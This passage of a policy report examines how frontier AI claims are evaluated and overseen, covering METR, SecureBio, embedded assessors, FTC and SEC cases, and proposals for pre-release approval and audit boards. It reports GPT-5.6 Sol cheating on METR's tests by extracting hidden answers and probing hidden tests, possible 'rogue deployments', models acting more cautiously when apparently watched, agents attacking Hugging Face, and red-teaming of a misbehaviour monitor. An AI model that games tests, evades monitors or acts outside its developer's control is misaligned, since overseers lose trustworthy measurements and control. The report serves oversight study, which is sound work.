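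The two institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union are trying to agree on measurement methods. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI, but the network cannot make a company give them access.

The European AI Office has more legal power. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model when it investigates serious risks or a developer's compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The office does not use this power to approve the scores in product announcements.

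### METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donations provide most of its funding. It accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it free access to their models. AISI is among its funders, and METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office, so the public and private evaluators are not entirely separate.

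In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, with no commitment to future access. For its later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier work. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which AI runs outside its developer's control, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

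Buck, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, notes that METR deliberately made it very hard to compare the four companies in that report. Companies may share more if they know nobody will rank them, but a customer choosing between them learns little from the report.

Buck also distinguishes between testing a model to generate new facts and analysing evidence that the developer supplies, which people often confuse. METR does both. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing. METR therefore sometimes publishes findings that are unfavourable to a company, even though it needs that company's cooperation for its next project.

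| Body | How it gets access | Who pays | What it publishes | Can a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Voluntary agreements | British taxpayers | Its own reports, without hazardous details | Yes |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements, or downloads of open-weight models | American taxpayers | Selected results | Yes, unless the model is open-weight |
| METR | A separate arrangement with each company | Donors, including AISI, and a small EU contract | Its own reports, sometimes after a company has reviewed them | Yes, unless the model is public |
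| European AI Office | Legal power, for certain purposes | The EU | Findings, within confidentiality rules | Not without risking a fine |

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

METR's best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which it uses to compare models on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a model with a horizon of 11 hours succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 11 hours. The horizon is not how long the model can run, and the model may finish the tasks much faster than a person would.

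To find the horizon, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on the tasks, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)ᵇ]

The number *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50 percent when a task is as long as the horizon, whatever *b* is. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 11.3 hours, the model would complete 80 percent of tasks that take a person about 2.8 hours and 33 percent of those that take 22.6 hours.

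In June 2026, METR (2026) applied this method to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied two versions of the model and let METR read its private reasoning. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method to get a better result. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what was in a hidden set of tests.

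An evaluator has to decide how to score attempts in which a model cheats. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 70 percent if it counts cheating as success, and 50 percent if it discards the four attempts. METR calculated Sol's horizon under each of these rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
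|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks. The top of the range in the middle row is almost six years, at 2,000 working hours a year.

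Each rule for scoring cheating has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure penalises a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with programming skill when it may only have found the answer. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. The highest estimate is also far outside the range where METR considers its tasks reliable.

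Even the lowest figure could be too high, because METR could penalise only the cheating it detected, and any successful cheating it missed counted as honest work. METR also thinks that the harness prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. For these reasons, it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

A certifier would normally fix the scoring rule in advance, as METR did, and this rule was adequate while cheating was rare. In the IDx-DR trial, the most pessimistic assumption about missing gradings lowered sensitivity by less than seven percentage points, but the choice of scoring rule changed METR's estimate for Sol by a factor of at least 24.

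METR could not measure what it set out to measure, even though it designed its own tasks, took no money from OpenAI and had no product to sell. Its independence did make it easier to believe its admission that the numbers were unreliable, since a company launching a model would have been tempted to publish only one of those numbers.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Because its own test had failed, METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it.

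OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account of its evaluation before publication. METR understood that the teams would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

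### Four days to test Astra

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluation organisations, has issued a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for this kind of work. Its members helped to write it, including SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. SecureBio's account of how it applies the standard covers five subjects:

- Access: SecureBio asks for a version close to the one on sale and another without safety filters, and discloses which versions it received.
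- Conflicts of interest: payment never depends on the findings, and SecureBio discloses who funded the work.
- Control of the analysis: SecureBio chooses the methods and writes its own conclusions.
- Methods and results: SecureBio discloses which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, and what results it got.
- Sensitive information: SecureBio withholds hazardous details. A developer may point out confidential information but may not remove a result because it is unfavourable.

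AEF-1 is an agreement among evaluators and does not bind developers. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an independent evaluation under AEF-1 often needs at least 20 business days. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five, and SecureBio received four. SecureBio had already narrowed its assessment to fit the shorter period. But because it followed the standard, readers could find out about the missing time.

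Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the work is rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that complains may lose its access, and the company can still release the model. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

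The companies describe the same arrangement as flexibility. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, wrote in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that developers engage assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It acknowledged that few organisations can do the work and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. It also cautioned, fairly, that some tests would expose a company's trade secrets. But a developer that decides how deeply assessors test can choose a depth at which a problem is unlikely to appear.

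An evaluator with too little access to a company can mark it down or guess, and Buck uses the website AI Lab Watch to show the problem with each. The site gave Google a poor rating for security because the company disclosed little about it, which made the ratings less credible to some Google DeepMind staff. If the site had made its best guess instead, a company with weak security would have gained by keeping quiet. SecureBio's policy is to say publicly when it had too little access to judge, just as an actuary can decline to give an opinion.

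Evaluators also have ties to the companies. METR has disclosed that its free access gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers, that it shares an office building with some of their staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need relevant experience, so their careers have probably crossed with those of the people they assess. Steamboat inspectors had the same problem, but their authority did not depend on the shipowners' goodwill.

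### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and talk to the people who build it, instead of waiting for the finished product and then working to a two-week deadline.

Anthropic announced the first partnership six days later, with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

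The choice of Accenture was awkward because the firm also helps Anthropic sell its AI tools to businesses. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that one of their minimum conditions was that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with a frontier company. Accenture appears to fail that condition. Anthropic also pays for the work directly, though it says that pooled or government money should replace its own in the long term. It was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds. Critics of METR include the former White House adviser David Sacks, who questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

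OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Study models during training to find faults and improve their alignment |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
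| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

These investigations are useful, but they mostly concern safety claims. None of the four tasks is to check the benchmark scores in OpenAI's announcements. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is partly a supplier, though it will also publish findings.

The access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo will stay for four months, but OpenAI chooses which employees it may interview. If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so that employee could not report a problem to them without OpenAI knowing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI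 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also included procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI has instead linked the programme to the voluntary White House accord it signed in September.

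Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was more critical. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it has its own conflict of interest, but it quotes the terms accurately enough to be useful. They allow OpenAI to withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual property reasons. The magazine also describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The investigators had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

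Longer stays should help with that problem but may make auditors less independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he expects auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with employees to find it harder to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Equitable Life, whose appointed actuary eventually ran the company, is an extreme example of what they fear.

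An embedded evaluator may also see a model behave better than it does elsewhere. Researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. Working inside the company does not solve that problem, and may make it worse if the model can detect that it is being used there.

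Evaluators embedded in a company can still find faults that it has missed. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the system that OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found some.

### Punishing a false claim afterwards

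American regulators can also act after a company has made a false claim, and can demand documents without its consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has acted against several sellers of AI products over such claims.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found an accuracy of only 53 percent on general writing. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on an equal mix of human and AI texts. According to the FTC, the model behind the tool had been trained to classify only academic writing, so Workado may have advertised a result on academic writing as if it applied to all text.

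To win such a case, the FTC must show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions, but not that the company meant to deceive them. A company that advertises a measurable result must also have a reasonable basis for it before publishing, so a claim can be unlawful simply because the company never tested it. This partly resembles the FDA's rule that the maker carries the burden of proof, but the FTC enforces its requirement only after the product is on sale.

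Workado settled with the FTC without a fine. The final order of August 2025 barred the company from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence, and required it to keep that evidence and notify customers. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek a penalty for each later breach of an order.

The DoNotPay case is closer to the claim that Astra approaches legal work like a sharp lawyer. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The FTC did not have to establish how well the product worked, because the company had no adequate test to support its claim.

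The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) separately protects investors from false claims about AI. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. Delphia had told clients that it used their data to make its predictions smarter, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. Under the rules for advisers, the SEC needed to show only that the firms had been careless, not that they had intended to deceive. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

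Fraud is harder to prove, because prosecutors must show an intent to deceive, but the penalties are much heavier. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with misleading investors who had put in more than $42 million. He had told them that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines completed them by hand and that the automation rate was effectively zero. Each of the two charges carries up to 20 years in prison.

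In all these cases the authorities could compare a definite statement with a simple fact, such as a test result or who was doing the work. Claims about frontier research can seldom be checked this way. Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 was a genuine score, and OpenAI disclosed the harness in a footnote. The FTC judges the overall impression of an advertisement, so a footnote does not always excuse a misleading headline. But the agency would still have to show that the comparison mattered to customers, and few people choose software for its skill at puzzle games. A new proof in fluid mechanics is even less like an advertisement, even if it helps the company's reputation. If a customer calls a model sharp, a court may treat the remark as opinion.

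Authorities may find it easier to act on harm than on exaggerated claims. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, ITPro reported. Those incidents had already happened, so a verdict on them would come too late to serve as a safety test.

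### When AI companies sell shares

A public share offering in the United States makes exaggeration riskier. The company must file a registration statement that describes its business, and buyers can sue if the statement is false or misleading about something important. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection that listed companies usually have for forecasts does not cover an initial public offering. An AI company that put a misleading benchmark comparison in its registration statement could owe investors far more than Workado's customers could have recovered.

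Lawyers can reduce the risk by leaving the comparison out or adding warnings, so an offering's filing may be more careful than the company's website. Investors can still sue over statements made elsewhere, but they then generally have to prove intent or recklessness, and that the falsehood caused their loss.

Securities law already allows for outside certifiers. Accountants, engineers and other experts who agree to be named as certifying part of a registration statement can be liable to investors if that part is false, unless they investigated it reasonably. A company could ask an AI evaluator to certify its capability claims in this way, but an evaluator that had only four business days to test the model would have good reason to refuse.

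## The proposal for government approval before release

A law could end outside evaluators' dependence on companies' goodwill by forbidding the release of a frontier model until a government agency has reviewed it. Both supporters and critics call this an "FDA for AI". Proposals under that name differ in what the agency would review and when. Most focus on danger, so a model could pass even if its maker had exaggerated what it can do.

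### What an "FDA for AI" would review

The lawyer Andrew Tutt published "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017. In a passage reprinted in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), he argued that complex drugs resemble "black-box" algorithms, whose workings are hard to inspect. He hoped that lawmakers could learn from the FDA's century of crises instead of repeating them.

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI testified in the US Senate in favour of a licensing agency. He wanted models to pass specific tests, such as one for whether they could copy themselves and escape, and he wanted independent experts to audit the results. At the same hearing the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release. That summer Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed licensing frontier models, and compared this to licensing in aviation, banking and power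 generation. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a licensing law.

| Proposal | What the agency would review | At what point | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutt, 2017 | Safety and effectiveness of certain high-risk algorithms | Before sale | Yes |
| Altman, 2023 | Dangerous abilities of models above a set level of capability | Before release | Yes, and it could revoke a licence |
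| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Frontier models | Before wide release, and possibly before development | Yes |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Testing and risk management by makers of advanced general-purpose models and high-risk systems | Before the company gets a licence | Yes |
| AI Now Institute, 2024 | Safety and benefits of particular applications, with documentation of the models beneath them | Before sale | Yes, if lawmakers adopted it |

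The AI Now Institute took no position on whether to create a new agency. It preferred to review applications rather than the general-purpose models they are built on, because nobody could list in advance all the harms such a model might do. It also criticised AI policy for concentrating on harm and neglecting efficacy. An agency that followed this advice would ask a company to prove, for example, that its legal assistant helps lawyers, while Altman's agency could license the same product after establishing only that it does not copy itself. The AI Now version is therefore the closest to certifying capability claims.

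The institute also explained that drug makers cooperate with the FDA because they cannot market a drug without its approval, and that the agency's influence drops sharply once the drug is on sale. Physicians and insurers provide a second check, since they can decline to recommend or pay for a drug that the FDA should not have approved. AI companies need no comparable approval before release, and large ones can treat fines as an ordinary expense.

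### The order of June 2026

Mythos, an Anthropic model, revived the idea in the spring of 2026. It could find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic gave access only to a small group of companies. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which such models would be released to the public after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

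In late May, President Trump called off the signing of a first draft of the executive order hours before the ceremony, because of concerns that it would slow American companies competing with China. He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version allows up to 30 days.

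*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, told officials to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer.

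The order lets the government set a standard, though a secret one, and see the evidence if the company agrees. It does not grant a certifier's third power, which is to withhold permission. It covers only cyber capability, so it does not apply to most of what companies advertise.

The order's clause on licensing states only that nothing in its section authorises a mandatory licence or other advance permission. Congress could still create such a requirement, and officials could still use powers they hold under other laws. Many accounts overstate the clause by treating the order as a ban on licensing. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), for instance, describes the order as closing the door on an FDA for AI.

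They did so within weeks. When Anthropic expanded access to Mythos and to another model, Claude Fable, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic found the rule too complex to enforce and shut the models down, according to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Fable came back weeks later with new restrictions. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

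On 3 July Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". He said that an agency that made companies hire a team of lawyers before each release would put "sand in the gears" of progress (quoted in PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). By then the government had kept one company's models off the market without such an agency.

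*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August, sources told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that he might have to withhold some parts for security, but warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers and could let the large ones shape the rules. The secrecy also makes the review useless to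 customers, because they cannot know what a model had to do to pass.

### The task force

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its report is due within 120 days, in February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report will cover standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The task force is also considering whether the law should make AI companies tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards.

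Clayton has concentrated on what happens after something goes wrong. He said on 17 October that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His examples included a test in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The task force discussed national standards for reporting such incidents at a meeting on 12 November. On 3 December it met the companies that signed the White House accord and agreed dates for internal controls and outside auditors, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The task force had announced no plan to approve models before release.

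A binding approval rule would almost certainly need a new law. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. An AI bill would need 60 votes to get through the Senate. Wiblin, who favours strong rules, thinks this is possible. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override the veto, which means about 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans even if every Democrat voted for it. Wiblin thinks this would be hard at present, although he cites polling in which four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

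### Can the government measure the danger?

The argument for approval starts from harm to outsiders, which Friedman accepted as a serious reason for licensing. Lawsuits cannot undo a blackout, so someone should test a model before release and have the power to refuse it. Giving the government this job assumes four things, all of which critics dispute: that officials can measure the danger, that they can keep up with new models, that the approval power will stay out of politics, and that the delay will not let foreign rivals take the lead.

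In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Lyons (2026) argues that nobody can measure a model's danger well enough to certify it. Researchers can estimate a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, but users may give a language model an almost endless range of requests, so some of its failures are "unknown unknowns" to which nobody can assign a probability. Developers have full access to their models and still cannot stop them from producing fabricated information. Lyons concludes that a government certificate would provide a false sense of security.

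Just Security accepts much of this but makes an exception for cybersecurity. Whether a model can exploit a known flaw is a fairly objective question, because the attack either works or fails. A test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon is much harder to agree on.

That is a good argument for refusing releases but a weaker one for approving them. A model that breaks into a well-defended test system clearly has the ability, but when a model fails, the test may have been too weak to reveal the ability. Just Security also gives the order too much credit for solving the measurement problem. In June the order had only instructed officials to build a benchmark, and outside researchers cannot check whether the benchmark works because it is classified.

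Lyons sets the standard for approval too high. The FDA approves a drug only for a stated use, and an AI agency could likewise certify that a particular version, in a particular harness, stayed below a threshold for cyber attacks. The agency would have to state on the certificate that it had not examined most of the unknown failures Lyons raises.

### Can it keep pace?

A standard FDA drug review takes about ten months. The research institute Epoch AI found that the leading model on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, kept first place for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about six times during one drug review. An AI agency that worked at the FDA's speed would often approve models that their makers had already replaced.

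The comparison does not show that AI review is impossible. The seven-week figure measures how long a model stays first among all companies, but an overtaken model may remain in use for a long time, and the new leader may be only slightly better. The figure also partly reflects the absence of an approval rule, since holding back every model would change how often the lead moved. Review also need not take ten months. The FDA authorised the eye-screening system IDx-DR in three months, and the June order allows 30 days.

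The number of reviewers may matter more than the length of the review. Suppose developers submit one model a week to an agency with 30 examiners. Each model gets 30 person-weeks of work on average, whether its review lasts a month or a year, because a longer review only means that more models are under review at once. Developers who expect a 30-day wait can still release models as often as before if each model is ready to submit 30 days earlier.

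The American government's testing centre, CAISI, had about 30 staff in May 2026, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. It had received $30 million since 2024 and completed 40 evaluations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, called it "chronically underfunded" and proposed $50 million to $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a larger centre that would cost up to $155 million a year to run, plus at least as much again to set up. AI companies spend far more than these sums, but funding alone would not end the shortage of independent examiners.

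An agency could also save time by adopting something like the FDA's protocol for software updates. It would have to decide whether a new harness should require a new review, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that it sometimes should.

### Would approval stay out of politics?

Londoño expects any approving agency to punish companies that the government dislikes. He argues that the danger is greater with AI than with most products because models produce speech. His main evidence is the Fable episode, which he says resulted in "a licensing system in disguise". The government gave no public standard for what made the model too dangerous, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted.

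But that episode happened without an approval law. Londoño opposes FDA-style approval but still concludes that the informal system is worse in some ways, because a law would at least require public reasons and allow appeals. The June order expressly gives companies no right they could enforce in court. Londoño also infers that companies which avoid the voluntary tests will face retaliation. But he reports that Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe, so taking part had not protected the company.

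Political influence can also come from the companies. Lyons, like Friedman and the start-up group Engine, worries that licensing protects established firms. A good law would have to address this problem, perhaps by exempting models below a certain capability. Congress could also require published criteria, deadlines and written reasons for each refusal, as it did for steamboat inspectors in 1852. Those rules would make abuse easier to see, but a president who appoints the agency's head would still have influence over the agency.

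### Would rivals abroad gain?

Concern about China stopped the first draft of the order, even though that draft was voluntary. A mandatory review would delay American companies' sales and customer feedback, but it need not stop them from training the next model or using the new one in their own research. A 30-day review would therefore cost at most a month of sales for each model, while a ten-month review could give a foreign competitor time to catch up.

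An approval law could apply to foreign models sold in the United States, as drug approval does to foreign drugs. It would work poorly against open-weight models, which Americans could download from abroad. Just Security objects that a voluntary framework cannot bind a laboratory controlled by a foreign adversary, but a mandatory American law could not bind that laboratory either if it did no business in the United States. The main advantage of a mandatory law is that it would bind domestic companies that would otherwise refuse to cooperate or later change their minds.

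Lyons would rely on the companies' own judgment and on lawsuits. He points out that Anthropic found the danger in Mythos and held the model back without a government order. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. The attack weakens his case for self-policing, but a review at release would have come too late to prevent it, because the agents were not yet on sale. Only a rule that governed development, as Anderljung and colleagues contemplated, could have applied, and it would have had to cover how companies run their tests.

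### Why European supervision is not certification

The European Union has more power over general-purpose models than the American government has under the June order, but it does not approve them before release. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that makes a model with "systemic risk", roughly one powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale, must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. It can put the model on the market without waiting for the Commission to respond.

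Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Besides demanding access, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

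The Commission supervises models rather than certifying them, because a model goes on sale first and the Commission needs grounds to intervene. If the Commission does nothing, a buyer cannot tell whether officials examined the model and were satisfied or never looked at it. The Commission's powers could still make companies' published results more reliable, since a company that expects an official to repeat its safety tests has more reason to report the results accurately.

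### The Boeing 737 MAX

An agency's power to refuse approval can become weak if the agency lacks the staff to use it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do many of the checks on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than the agency does, but the company whose design they are checking pays their salaries.

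Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down automatically and relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing greatly increased how far the software could move the tail surface that controls the nose, but not all the FAA officials assessing the aircraft learned of the change. Boeing staff also misled the agency about how the software worked, and the agency agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

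The certificate made matters worse in one respect, because airlines and foreign regulators had relied on it. An AI agency with 30 staff would be under similar pressure to let developers test their own models, and it might also not be told about a late change. In 2020 Congress required aircraft makers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. Congress did not end this delegation, because the FAA could not do all the work itself.

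## The proposal for private auditors under a supervising board

In accounting, private outside firms audit companies' books, and a board checks the firms. In January 2026 a large group of researchers proposed a similar arrangement for AI companies.

### What accounting changed after Enron

An American company that sells shares to the public must hire and pay an outside accounting firm to audit its accounts each year. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that hid large debts in partnerships it had set up. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen, whose staff had shredded Enron documents, collapsed the following year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which makes the proposal for AI, notes that Enron paid Andersen $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Andersen was therefore auditing work it had helped to design, and it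 could have lost both fees if it had objected to Enron's accounts.

Until 2002 the accounting profession largely policed itself through peer review, in which one firm checked another's work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 gave the job to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation whose members the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints. An accounting firm must register with the board before it may audit a listed company. The board writes auditing standards, inspects a selection of each firm's audits, and can fine a firm or revoke its registration. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years.

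The act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire the auditor, but the company being audited still pays.

### Did the inspections improve audits?

Most of the evidence suggests they did. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* compared both the board's reports and the older peer reviews with signs of poor auditing, such as clients later having to correct their accounts. The board's reports distinguished good auditors from bad ones, but the study found no evidence that the peer reviews did.

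Auditors of listed companies often have to give an opinion on a client's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that firms issued more adverse opinions after inspectors identified more faults in their work on controls. The additional adverse opinions went to clients that warranted them. This counts against auditors' objection that inspectors' findings mostly reflect differences of professional judgment, in which case firms might have become harsher just to please the inspectors.

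Investors also responded to the inspections. The board began inspecting different companies' auditors at different times, so *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* could compare companies before and after inspections began. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings afterward, which suggests that investors trusted the reported figures more. According to CFO, Nemit Shroff of MIT found that companies raised significantly more outside capital after the board disclosed its report on their auditor. Neither result proves that the accounts became more accurate, but a supervising board is supposed to make honest accounts easier to believe.

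Daniel Aobdia, who studied the board's data while working there, found that after inspectors criticised a firm's audit of a client, the firm spent more time on that client and the quality of its work rose. But after a clean inspection, the firm spent less time and the quality fell, according to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* reports that, outside the four largest firms, clients of firms inspected every year may have received better audits and paid significantly higher fees than clients of firms inspected every three years.

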